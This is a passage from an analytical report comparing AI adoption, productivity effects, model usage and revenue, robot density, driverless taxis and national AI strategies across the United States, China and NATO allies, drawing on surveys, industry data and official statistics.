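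### How often workers use AI

Surveys of workers do not rely on one manager to answer for a whole company. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey, about 41% of American workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their job, and 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. It also found that 16% used it daily, double the 8% it found in mid-2025.

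*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption in the United States as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Use varies a lot even among colleagues who do nearly the same work, so differences in access can't fully explain who uses it.

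Few surveys ask people in North America and Europe the same question about AI at work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. An executive who asks a chatbot only a few questions a week may therefore count as a regular user.

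Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) finds that a third of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. The Real-Time Population Survey found that about half of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it outside work in November 2025. The true gap is smaller, because Eurostat also includes people aged 65 to 74, only 7% of whom had used generative AI. The American result is far above the 28.3% in Stanford HAI's international ranking, which makes the country's 24th place there rather doubtful.

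### Why firms do not use AI

European and American surveys seem to give different reasons why firms don't use AI. In Eurostat's 2025 data, 70% of the firms asked cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% concerns about data protection. Only 18% said that AI was not useful to them. In the United States, 61.6% of businesses without AI said it was not applicable to their work, according to Poets & Quants (2026).

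The surveys ask different groups of firms why they don't use AI. Eurostat asks only those that have considered AI but don't use it, which were 11.1% of all EU firms in 2025. Another 20% already used AI, so about 69% had never considered it and weren't asked why. The American survey includes many firms like these. North Carolina's commerce department found that, among the state's businesses with no plans to use AI, 63% called it not applicable, 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 7% cost and 6% a shortage of skilled workers.

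The two results are consistent if most firms without AI see no use for it, and those that do see a use often lack the people to introduce it. Governments would then face two separate tasks. Training courses could help a Polish manufacturer that already wants software to inspect its products, but they would do little for a firm whose owner has never thought of a use for AI. Firms that answer "not applicable" may also be wrong, particularly if their owners know little about what current models can do.

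Good management seems to matter as well. Coyle and colleagues found that management practices in Britain are more closely associated with AI use than with the use of other technologies. Firms that set targets well or let local managers develop products were more likely to adopt AI. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may adopt everything useful sooner. But Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, heard a similar account from American executives, who said most companies had bought AI tools without working out what to do next. Buying more licences would raise such a company's adoption rate without making it more productive.

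This evidence supports Ding's emphasis on widespread skills more than the idea that access to the best model is decisive. Neither the European nor the American firms gave the quality of available models as a leading reason for not using AI.

### Output per worker

Widespread use of AI has not yet produced a clear rise in productivity. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, even though the share of firms using AI had risen by about two fifths in less than a year. Slower growth makes a large effect from AI less likely, but it does not show that AI had no effect, because productivity also depends on demand, investment and the mix of industries.

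Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and from rising wealth, and would have occurred even if using AI had made nobody more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

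Even real productivity gains from AI might be hard to see, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a worker uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and works twice as fast during that time. The worker then does 41.5 hours' worth of work, a gain of 3.75%. If 41% of workers did the same, total output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in productivity growth could easily hide.

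Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, though nine in ten had seen no effect from it on productivity or employment in the past three years. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Nearly nine in ten organisations in that survey used AI, so more than half of the users apparently saw no effect on profit.

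Reorganisation could explain part of the delay. Economists describe a "J-curve", in which a firm first spends time and money on training and new ways of working. These costs appear in its accounts before the benefits do, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. The slow gains from electricity fit this pattern. But the data can't yet distinguish a delayed benefit from a small one, so the J-curve is not a sufficient reason to dismiss weak results.

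European evidence is slightly more positive. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026), written for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity between 2021 and 2025. Its fixed-effects regression removes differences that stay constant over time, such as Denmark's long-standing wealth, but can't rule out that growing companies had more money to spend on AI, or that something else raised productivity at the same time. The strongest links were with image recognition and process automation, so the result may be weak evidence about chatbots. In another EU survey, reported in Euronews' *Generative KI in EU-Unternehmen* (2026), only 21% of firms had seen clear benefits from generative AI so far.

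Danish tax and wage records cover every employee, so researchers can follow individual firms more closely. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) measured how far employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 departed from its earlier trend, and compared this with the same measure for firms without AI. By late 2025, employment at the early adopters had fallen 11% further behind trend than at firms without AI. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired less but did not lay more people off.

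If these firms produced as much as before, their output per worker must have risen, but the finding is about employment, and some of them may have been losing business. The finding also suggests that managers' reports can miss real changes. Tabarrok reports that in the American Census survey of 2025–26, 95.7% of responding businesses said AI had not changed their total employment. A manager who hires one person fewer than planned may not think of that as an effect of AI.

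The evidence on productivity is even weaker for China. The NDRC official quoted by Xinhua spoke of AI's "enormous potential" to improve efficiency and cut costs, but Xinhua's report gives no figure for output per worker. Without that figure, even a well-defined adoption rate of 80% would not show that China was gaining more from AI than Denmark or the United States.

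## Usage and revenue records of AI models

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Software logs, download counters and company accounts do not, but each covers only the people who use certain companies' systems. According to these records, people in several NATO countries use AI more than Americans do, developers worldwide have adopted Chinese open-weight models in large numbers, and two American companies earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI firms.

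### What the records count

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of AI use between countries, covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft uses anonymised activity from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that a user is anyone aged 15 to 64 who visited any of 19 AI tools at least once during the period. The 19 include DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot AI's Kimi. Microsoft also warns that it has limited data for parts of China.

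Anthropic's Economic Index sorts a sample of Claude conversations from the company's own logs by task, and compares each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population. The logs show in detail what people do with AI, but only for Anthropic's customers. They contain almost nothing about users in China, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there.

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many companies' models through one connection. It ranks models by the number of tokens used, so one program that continuously reads long documents can count for more than thousands of people asking short questions. Customers can switch models easily, which probably attracts developers who care about price. The rankings exclude usage outside OpenRouter, such as that of a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a person using ChatGPT.

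Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, counts downloads. These counts don't directly measure use, because a model downloaded once may serve a million users or none, and automated systems can download the same file repeatedly. China restricts access to the site, so the counts mainly reflect demand outside China.

Chinese officials publish national token volumes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites a rise from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to over 30 trillion in late 2025. That is about 21,000 tokens a day for every person in China, far more than most people would exchange with a chatbot. Automated programs and long documents probably account for much of the volume. The United States has no comparable official figure.

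### Use per person

The table combines the ranking in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with Stanford HAI's count of notable models. China's usage figure is from the second half of 2025.

| Country | Working-age people using generative AI | World rank | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 48.6% | 3 | 0 |
| France | 47.8% | 5 | 1 |
| Spain | 44.2% | 6 | 0 |
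| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 8 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 42.1% | 9 | 0 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 15 | 1 |
| United States | 31.3% | 21 | 50 |
| Denmark | 31.2% | 22 | 0 |
| Germany | 31.1% | 23 | 0 |
| Poland | 31.0% | 24 | 0 |
| China | 16.3% | Below 25 | 30 |

Belgium, Sweden and Hungary also ranked above the United States, for a total of nine allies. In the second quarter, the American rate rose to 33.0% but the country stayed in 21st place, while France and Norway approached 50%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口 AI 采用率 2026Q2 达 18.8%，环比增长 1%* (2026).

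The United States and China, which build most of the models, therefore rank below many countries that build none. This fits Ding's view that inventing a technology and spreading it are separate achievements. However, visiting a chatbot is a very weak form of diffusion. Denmark and Poland, for example, are level in Microsoft's ranking, although Danish firms are about five times as likely as Polish firms to use AI.

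Microsoft's rates are also much lower than those from surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey's rate was far above Microsoft's 28.3% for late 2025, and Eurostat's rate for Danes was about 1.7 times Microsoft's. The 28.3% in Stanford HAI's ranking is Microsoft's own figure, so the ranking does not independently confirm it.

The difference is even larger for China. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted more than 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, an adoption rate of over 50%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). That is at least three times Microsoft's rate, which would amount to about 160 million people. The Chinese figure is about half a year newer and may use a looser definition, but the tools missing from Microsoft's data probably explain much of the gap. Microsoft's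 data are good enough to show that the United States is not far ahead of its allies in personal use, but too limited to support the claim that Americans use AI nearly twice as much as Chinese people do.

### Chinese models outside China

Chinese models have led American ones in downloads on Hugging Face since August 2025. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, according to the Commission, and developers were uploading derivatives (adapted versions) of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives.

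OpenRouter's records suggest that developers also run Chinese models. In mid-July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese (Fortune, 2026). *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts the Chinese share of tokens at 56% or 61%, depending on the method. The share of Meta, whose Llama models once dominated open-weight AI, had fallen below 1%.

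Website traffic gives the opposite result. The Commission cites a RAND study in which American models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model sites in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. These figures leave out phone apps and are older than the OpenRouter data, but the results probably differ mainly because the users do. A developer can compare prices and change models by editing a line of code, whereas most other people go to a chatbot they already know.

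Evidence about particular firms is mostly anecdotal. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots, and BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes media reports that Siemens and other European firms are experimenting with Chinese open-weight models. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz roughly estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The Commission repeats this figure, but it is one investor's impression and is no basis for estimating use among established companies. Some of those companies may avoid Chinese models because of concerns about censorship or security. NIST found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

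### Does open release strengthen Chinese industry?

Chinese laboratories have practical reasons to give their models away. A popular open model can bring a start-up engineers, investors and customers, and it lets companies short of chips share development costs. The government supports open release because it spreads AI without licence fees and reduces dependence on foreign software. According to the Commission's count of models in Epoch AI's database, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622.

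The Commission's staff paper argues that this strategy creates two loops that reinforce each other. In the digital loop, free weights and low prices attract developers, who adapt the models and share improvements that help Chinese laboratories build better ones. In the physical loop, factories and logistics firms use small versions of these open models, and their machines produce data that no competitor can collect from the web. These data improve the models and make further uses worthwhile. Small models need few advanced chips, so American export controls would do little to slow the physical loop.

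There is strong evidence that open release and low prices attract developers. Downloads, derivative models and OpenRouter traffic are all consistent with this. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Artificial Analysis gave the same score, cost $4.81.

It is less clear that this popularity improves Chinese models. Laboratories do build on one another's work. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train a version of Qwen that it says outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. But firms that run Qwen on their own servers need not give Alibaba anything in return, and when developers publish their improvements, American laboratories can use them too. Meta reportedly moved towards closed models partly because Chinese laboratories had used Llama to improve their own, which suggests that open release can help followers more than the company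 that pays for the original model.

Open-weight models plausibly help Chinese factories adopt AI, but the effect is poorly measured. Yicai Global reports that more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers above a minimum size had adopted AI by June 2026. That is far below the planning agency's figure of 80% for key industries, and it doesn't separate out manufacturers that used open-weight models. Some may not use language models, since a camera system that finds scratches on metal may not need one. The Commission also cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. If they are right, Chinese factories could do a lot with models well behind the frontier, but factories in Germany or Ohio could do the same with the same free weights.

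The step from factory data back to better models is the weakest. The Commission's example is a factory in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This is evidence that data can help the factory that collects it. To improve Chinese AI more widely, the owner would have to share the data with developers, and lessons from one production line would have to work on others. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Some Chinese robot makers publish training data, but foreign companies can use it too.

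The digital loop therefore has some evidence to support it, but the physical loop is still largely a forecast. The case for the physical loop would be much more convincing if, in factories that had contributed no data, models trained on shared factory data clearly outperformed models trained without it.

### What the companies earn

Revenue figures differ greatly from download figures. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, such as a month, extrapolated to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past 12 months. In October, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as these two companies. At the August rate, that would be roughly $10 billion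 a year.

Low prices account for a large part of the gap. If Chinese companies charged a quarter of the American price for everything, as Moonshot AI roughly did for Kimi K2.5, revenue equal to 10% of the American total would correspond to 40% of the American volume. At the same prices, Chinese models with 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter would receive about 28% of the spending. Real prices vary a lot between models, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that low prices alone cannot explain a tenfold difference.

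Weak willingness to pay is a more plausible explanation for the rest than weak interest in AI, given 700 million users and the growth in token use. The Commission notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software and that the government subsidises access to models that are already cheap. Open weights also limit developers' revenue, because customers can run a model without paying its developer or can pay another company to host it.

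Chinese AI companies rely on revenue from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing charges, while subscriptions and direct access fees are common abroad, according to Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*. Alibaba can give Qwen away and profit when customers rent its servers. Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China, quoted by ForkLog, says Chinese start-ups often prefer quick returns from short projects such as government contracts, because winning customers worldwide takes more capital than they can easily raise at home.

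Any revenue missed because of these differences is probably too small to close the gap. Epoch AI's study examined revenue from apps, model access, licensing, and enterprise and government work, as well as indirect income from cloud services and advertising. The most likely explanation is therefore heavy use at low prices, with much of that use either free or billed by someone other than the model's developer.

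### Whether low revenue limits research

A laboratory can spend far more than it earns if investors cover the difference. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic projected an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, so revenue would cover less than half of its operating costs. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of that year, according to The Politic's *The Problem of AI Profitability in the U.S. and China*.

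Revenue still matters because investors provide more funding to companies whose sales are growing. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. At the August rate, OpenAI and Anthropic take in that much in a little over two days. Chinese AI companies as a group have more money available. Their investment and financing deals totaled about 250 billion yuan ($37 billion) in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in all of 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can also fund research with income from their other businesses.

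Export controls and Huawei's limited output restrict the supply of chips to Chinese laboratories, so more money would not necessarily get them more compute. American companies face fewer such limits. Epoch AI finds that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. Low revenue could therefore hold Chinese laboratories back more if chips became easier to obtain.

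Followers may also need less money, because a company that can learn from the leader's methods should need fewer experiments and can devote more of its research compute to training its final models. Epoch AI compared spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI and found that MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, which is too little evidence to settle the question. Chinese laboratories have so far stayed within months of the frontier on much lower revenue. They would probably have to spend more to overtake the leaders, because they would need to test more new ideas themselves.

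NATO allies contribute to the American advantage as customers. When a user in Norway or Spain pays for ChatGPT, that country gets any productivity gain, and the subscription helps fund OpenAI's next model. High use in Europe can therefore both make European economies more productive and widen the American lead in research.

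## Robots, factories and vehicles

Chatbot logs don't cover most of the AI that runs machines, so evidence on those uses comes from counts of robots and reports on individual factories and vehicle fleets. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States, but the two countries install roughly the same number per manufacturing worker. Neither comparison shows how many of the robots use AI.

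### Robot installations

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, compiles figures from robot suppliers and national robotics associations. It counts a machine as an industrial robot if users can reprogram it for different tasks and it moves along at least three axes. Most press comparisons use its data for 2024, when China installed about 295,000 robots and the United States 34,200 (Rogelberg, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, 2026). The gap has since grown, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which gives these figures for 2025.

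| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| Italy | About 7,800 | −11% |
| France | Almost 4,500 | −8% |
| Spain | About 4,300 | −15% |
| Canada | Almost 4,000 | +5% |

China accounted for 59% of the world's robot installations. The summary gives no figure for Turkey, a NATO ally with a large car industry, but Turkey must have installed fewer than the 10,500 robots installed in sixth-placed India. Germany's 41% share of EU installations implies an EU total of about 60,000, so the allies together install considerably more robots than the United States. However, the EU total fell by 11% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

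The number of robots a country installs in a single year depends heavily on a few industries. In 2025, Chinese electronics makers bought 96,400 robots and car makers bought 78,900, the latter up 38% from the year before. Installations in Chinese food and drink factories fell by 37% after rising by 86% in 2024, and those in textile factories fell by 92%. Car makers account for an even larger share of installations in the United States, at 13,500 of 38,000 robots, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). A new car plant can therefore raise a country's total even if robot use in its other factories hasn't changed.

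### Robots per worker

China has far more factory workers than the United States, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the size of the workforce. IFR does this with robot density, the number of robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In December 2022, it announced that China had passed the United States on this measure (*China overtakes USA in robot density*). IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third worldwide with 470 robots, compared with 295 for the United States. Müller (2025), in IFR's yearbook *World Robotics 2025*, raised the Chinese figure to 567.

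IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* later cut China's robot density for 2024 from 567 to 166, and its rank from third to 22nd, because of "updated labor market data". The number of robots was the same, but IFR divided it by a much larger workforce.

In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael had already found the problem by dividing IFR's count of Chinese robots by its density, which gave a workforce of about 37 million. IFR's president gave the same number in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024). It is close to an official Chinese figure of 35.8 million for "urban non-private units", which leaves out private companies and rural firms. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) gives the full count. At the end of 2023, China had 104.8 million manufacturing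 employees and another 18.4 million people in self-employed units, which are small businesses with fewer than four people on average.

The next table shows how much the choice of workforce figure matters by combining IFR's robot counts with each figure. For the United States and Germany, it uses the workforces implied by IFR's densities.

| Workforce counted | Workers | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2024 | New robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 |
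|---|---|---|---|
| China, urban non-private units | 35.8 million | 567 | 99 |
| China, all manufacturing employees | 104.8 million | 194 | 34 |
| China, including self-employed units | 123.2 million | 165 | 29 |
| United States | 12.8 million | 307 | 30 |
| Germany | 6.2 million | 449 | Just under 40 |

The first row matches IFR's old figure for China exactly. IFR's new figure of 166 implies a Chinese workforce of about 122 million, so IFR now seems to include the self-employed units. Its figure for the American workforce matches a count of payroll jobs, which leaves out the self-employed. China installed slightly more robots per employee than the United States in 2025, but slightly fewer per worker if the count includes China's small workshops. The difference is too small to rank the two countries, especially since the workforce figures are a year or two older than the installation figures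 and some of the robots went to firms outside manufacturing.

The United States still clearly leads China in the density of robots already at work. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade report on IFR's latest data, gives densities of 469 for Germany, 323 for the United States, 240 for the EU and 193 for China. In 2025, density rose by 27 in China and 16 in the United States. At that pace China would catch up in about 12 years, but if both countries kept their percentage growth, it would take about five. The shorter estimate is less likely because IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

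Popa reports that IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The revised figures weaken that explanation, because they show that China's rate of installation per worker is not exceptional. But robots save less money where wages are low, so it is still a considerable achievement for China, where wages are much lower, to install them at the American rate. State support could be part of the reason.

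### What AI does in a plant

Most industrial robots follow a fixed program. An engineer guides a welding arm through a series of points, the controller stores them, and the arm repeats the same path on every car body. The arm needs no AI as long as each body arrives in the same position. IFR's totals do not separate robots that use AI from those that don't, so they measure automation and are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, a factory with many robots is likely to have the engineers, sensors and electronic records that AI also requires.

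AI lets factories automate tasks that a fixed robot program cannot handle, such as picking jumbled parts from a bin. A camera photographs the bin, a trained model identifies a part that the robot can reach, and the software works out where to grip it and how to move the arm.

Visual inspection uses cameras, with or without robots. A model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts gives each new part a score, and the line rejects those above a chosen limit. Setting the limit is difficult because faults are rare. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 50 are faulty, and the system catches 98% of the faulty parts but also rejects 1% of the good ones. It will reject 49 faulty parts and about 100 good ones, so about two thirds of the rejected parts will be good. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 98% detection rate even if the factory had to pay people to recheck the rejects.

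Predictive maintenance detects signs that a machine will soon fail. Sensors record vibration, temperature or electric current, and software flags readings that depart from the machine's normal pattern, so technicians can replace a worn bearing during a planned stop. In process control, a model predicts how settings such as furnace temperature will affect the product, and adjusts those settings. Steelworks and chemical plants can use a lot of AI in these ways with very few robots.

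Scheduling software assigns orders to machines and sets when each one runs. Ten jobs on one machine can run in more than 3.6 million sequences, and optimisation programs have helped with such problems for decades. The newer systems also use language models. China Daily's *AI integration fuels manufacturing upgrade* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Black Lake Technologies uses more than ten AI agents to handle quotations, engineering, scheduling and order tracking. The agents share information about each order, so a change at one stage can alter the plans for later stages.

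No official count measures these five uses the same way in the United States, China and NATO allies. The Chinese planning agency claims 80% penetration but does not break that figure down by use.

### Results from three factories

The state-owned newspaper China Daily also reports on a Chinese headlight factory where a wheeled humanoid robot from JAKA Robotics sorts parts. JAKA's head of solutions said that the time per bin fell from 105 seconds to 28 after adjustments on site, and that the time needed to introduce the robot to a new task had fallen from 12 months to 57 days. The bin times seem to compare the robot with its own earlier speed, so they do not show whether it is faster or cheaper than a worker. The article gives no error rate.

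The best-documented American case took place at the German carmaker BMW's factory in South Carolina. Figure, a Californian robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded sheet-metal parts for welding there over about 11 months. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. Figure said the forearm was the part that failed most often. The report is good evidence that a humanoid can repeat one task on a working production line for a long time, but it is the robot maker's own account and doesn't include the cost or the amount of human help.

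At its plant in Regensburg, Germany, BMW uses predictive maintenance on the conveyors that carry cars through assembly. The software analyses data that the conveyors already produce, such as changes in their power consumption, so it needs no extra sensors. BMW said in 2023 that the system prevented about 500 minutes of stoppages a year, or roughly one shift. Stopping a car plant is expensive, so the system could easily pay for itself, but the gain is tiny compared with the plant's annual output.

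All three results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. They show that AI works in particular factories in each group of countries, but they are too few and too different to be used to rank the countries. The two BMW cases also show how quickly a multinational company can move a technique across the Atlantic, whichever country developed it.

### Driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi depends on AI much more directly than a welding robot does. Many times a second, its software has to identify pedestrians and other vehicles from camera, radar and laser data, predict where they will go, and plan a path around them. The number of rides without a human driver is therefore a better measure of working AI than the number of factory robots.

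Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week in the United States in November 2026, Fortune reported. Baidu said its Apollo Go service, the largest in China with a comparable figure, had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. These figures show that both countries have moved well beyond trials. They aren't enough to tell which country has more rides now, because the Chinese figure is a year older and leaves out other Chinese driverless taxi companies such as Pony.ai and WeRide.

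Waymo compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in similar conditions, and found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Waymo did the analysis itself, but American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so outsiders can check some of the data. They have much less data on the safety of the Chinese fleets.

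Self-driving cars with a good average record can still make serious mistakes in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it paused freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. Cars in one fleet share the same software, so a fault can affect all of them at once, unlike a mistake by one human driver.

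The NATO allies have strong car industries but no driverless taxi service as large as those in the United States and China. In 2025, Waymo announced plans to carry passengers in London, while Baidu and the American company Lyft announced plans for Germany and Britain. If these services grow, European cities could benefit from driverless transport while American and Chinese companies keep the driving data and much of the profit.

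### Humanoid robots

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, with the Shanghai company AgiBot accounting for more than 5,000. Factories installed 46 times as many ordinary industrial robots that year. China clearly leads in the number of humanoids, but many of the early buyers were laboratories, universities and entertainment businesses, so shipments are a poor measure of how much factories use them.

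The argument for humanoid robots is that a factory built for people could use them without rebuilding its workstations. For many tasks, however, a wheeled base or an ordinary arm is cheaper and more reliable. Specialised machines already have a much larger market than humanoids. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) lists 117,000 robots for transport and logistics among almost 250,000 professional service robots sold worldwide in 2025.

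Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success in a trial at Mercedes-Benz, which it called a proof of concept. If the 96% applies to each part, the robot has about a 66% chance of handling ten parts in a row without a failure (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66), and a person would have to deal with about 40 failures in every 1,000 parts. That could use up much of the labour saved. Figure's robots worked for much longer, but on a narrower task.

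The trial also suggests that a lead in general-purpose models could carry over into robotics. Google DeepMind builds its robot models on the same research as its language models, and a German carmaker supplied the production lines. China is also pursuing this combination of AI research and manufacturing under its 2026–2030 plan, which directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

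### The importance of the manufacturing base

Some analysts expect China's factories to determine the outcome of the AI competition. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argue in a paper that progress in one Chinese industry speeds up progress in related industries. For example, batteries, motors and sensors developed for electric cars are also useful in robots. China also lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it.

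If robots become much more capable, China could probably build and install them faster than any other country. The best evidence for this is the size of its market. Chinese robot makers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, five times as many as were sold in the entire United States. Production on that scale should lower costs and give engineers a great deal of practice.

However, foreign companies also benefit. Foreign suppliers sold about 159,000 robots in China in 2025, up 27%, and their sales grew faster than those of Chinese companies. China Daily reports that Siemens showed more than 20 new products at a Shanghai trade fair in October 2026, 13 of which it had developed in China. A German company can therefore learn from Chinese factories and use the results at home.

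Factories are a small part of most advanced economies. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of American output and a quarter of China's, while services make up about 80% of American output and a little under 60% of China's. If AI raised productivity by 10% in manufacturing alone, American output would rise by about 1% and Chinese output by 2.5%. The same improvement in services alone would raise American output by about 8% and Chinese output by just under 6%. For the same productivity improvement, the United States would therefore gain more from AI that could do office work than China would from AI that could run factories.

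China's workforce is also moving towards services. According to its economic census, companies and other organisations in services employed 264.7 million people at the end of 2023, 26% more than five years earlier. Employment in industry and construction fell by 5% over the same period. Even if China's factories adopt AI successfully, its growth will depend increasingly on shops, hospitals, offices and transport.

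The history of robots also offers little evidence that factory automation decides economic leadership. South Korea has 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than three times the American figure, and Japan has 452. Germany has the highest density of any NATO ally, yet its economy has barely grown since 2019. Robots may have kept German factories competitive, but they did not offset expensive energy, weak exports and slow growth in other sectors.

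The manufacturing argument is stronger for military power than for income. A country at war needs drones, ammunition and spare parts in large numbers, and better business software cannot replace them. China's factories could give it an important advantage in a war even if the American economy gained more from AI overall. That advantage would come mainly from manufacturing capacity China had before it began to add AI.

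## National strategies and the money behind them

China has pursued the same broad goals for AI since 2017 and reports that it has far exceeded its main numerical target. American presidents have agreed that the United States should lead in AI but disagreed about which rules would achieve that, and they have left most of the spending to private investors. The NATO allies have published many plans but put much less money behind them. A published plan proves little by itself, and Stanford HAI treats its map of national AI strategies as a record of intentions.

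### China's 2017 plan and its results

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for three dates (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

| Date | Core AI industry | Related industries | Goal for technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with advanced levels abroad |
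| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Some technologies and applications lead the world |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | China is the world's primary centre of AI innovation |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) followed this with an action plan for 2018 to 2020 that included concrete measures of progress, according to DigiChina's *Translation*.

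China's core AI industry has grown much faster than planned, by the official count. A research institute under MIIT estimated that it exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, up 40% in a year, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and more than the 2030 target. The growth rate implies about 860 billion yuan in 2024, so the industry passed the 2025 target at least a year early.

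The figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for China's AI industry in 2025 is doubtful. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites a private estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, so the industry would have had to grow 79-fold in eight years, or about 73% a year. Some of that growth must be real, but statisticians have probably also widened their definition of the industry.

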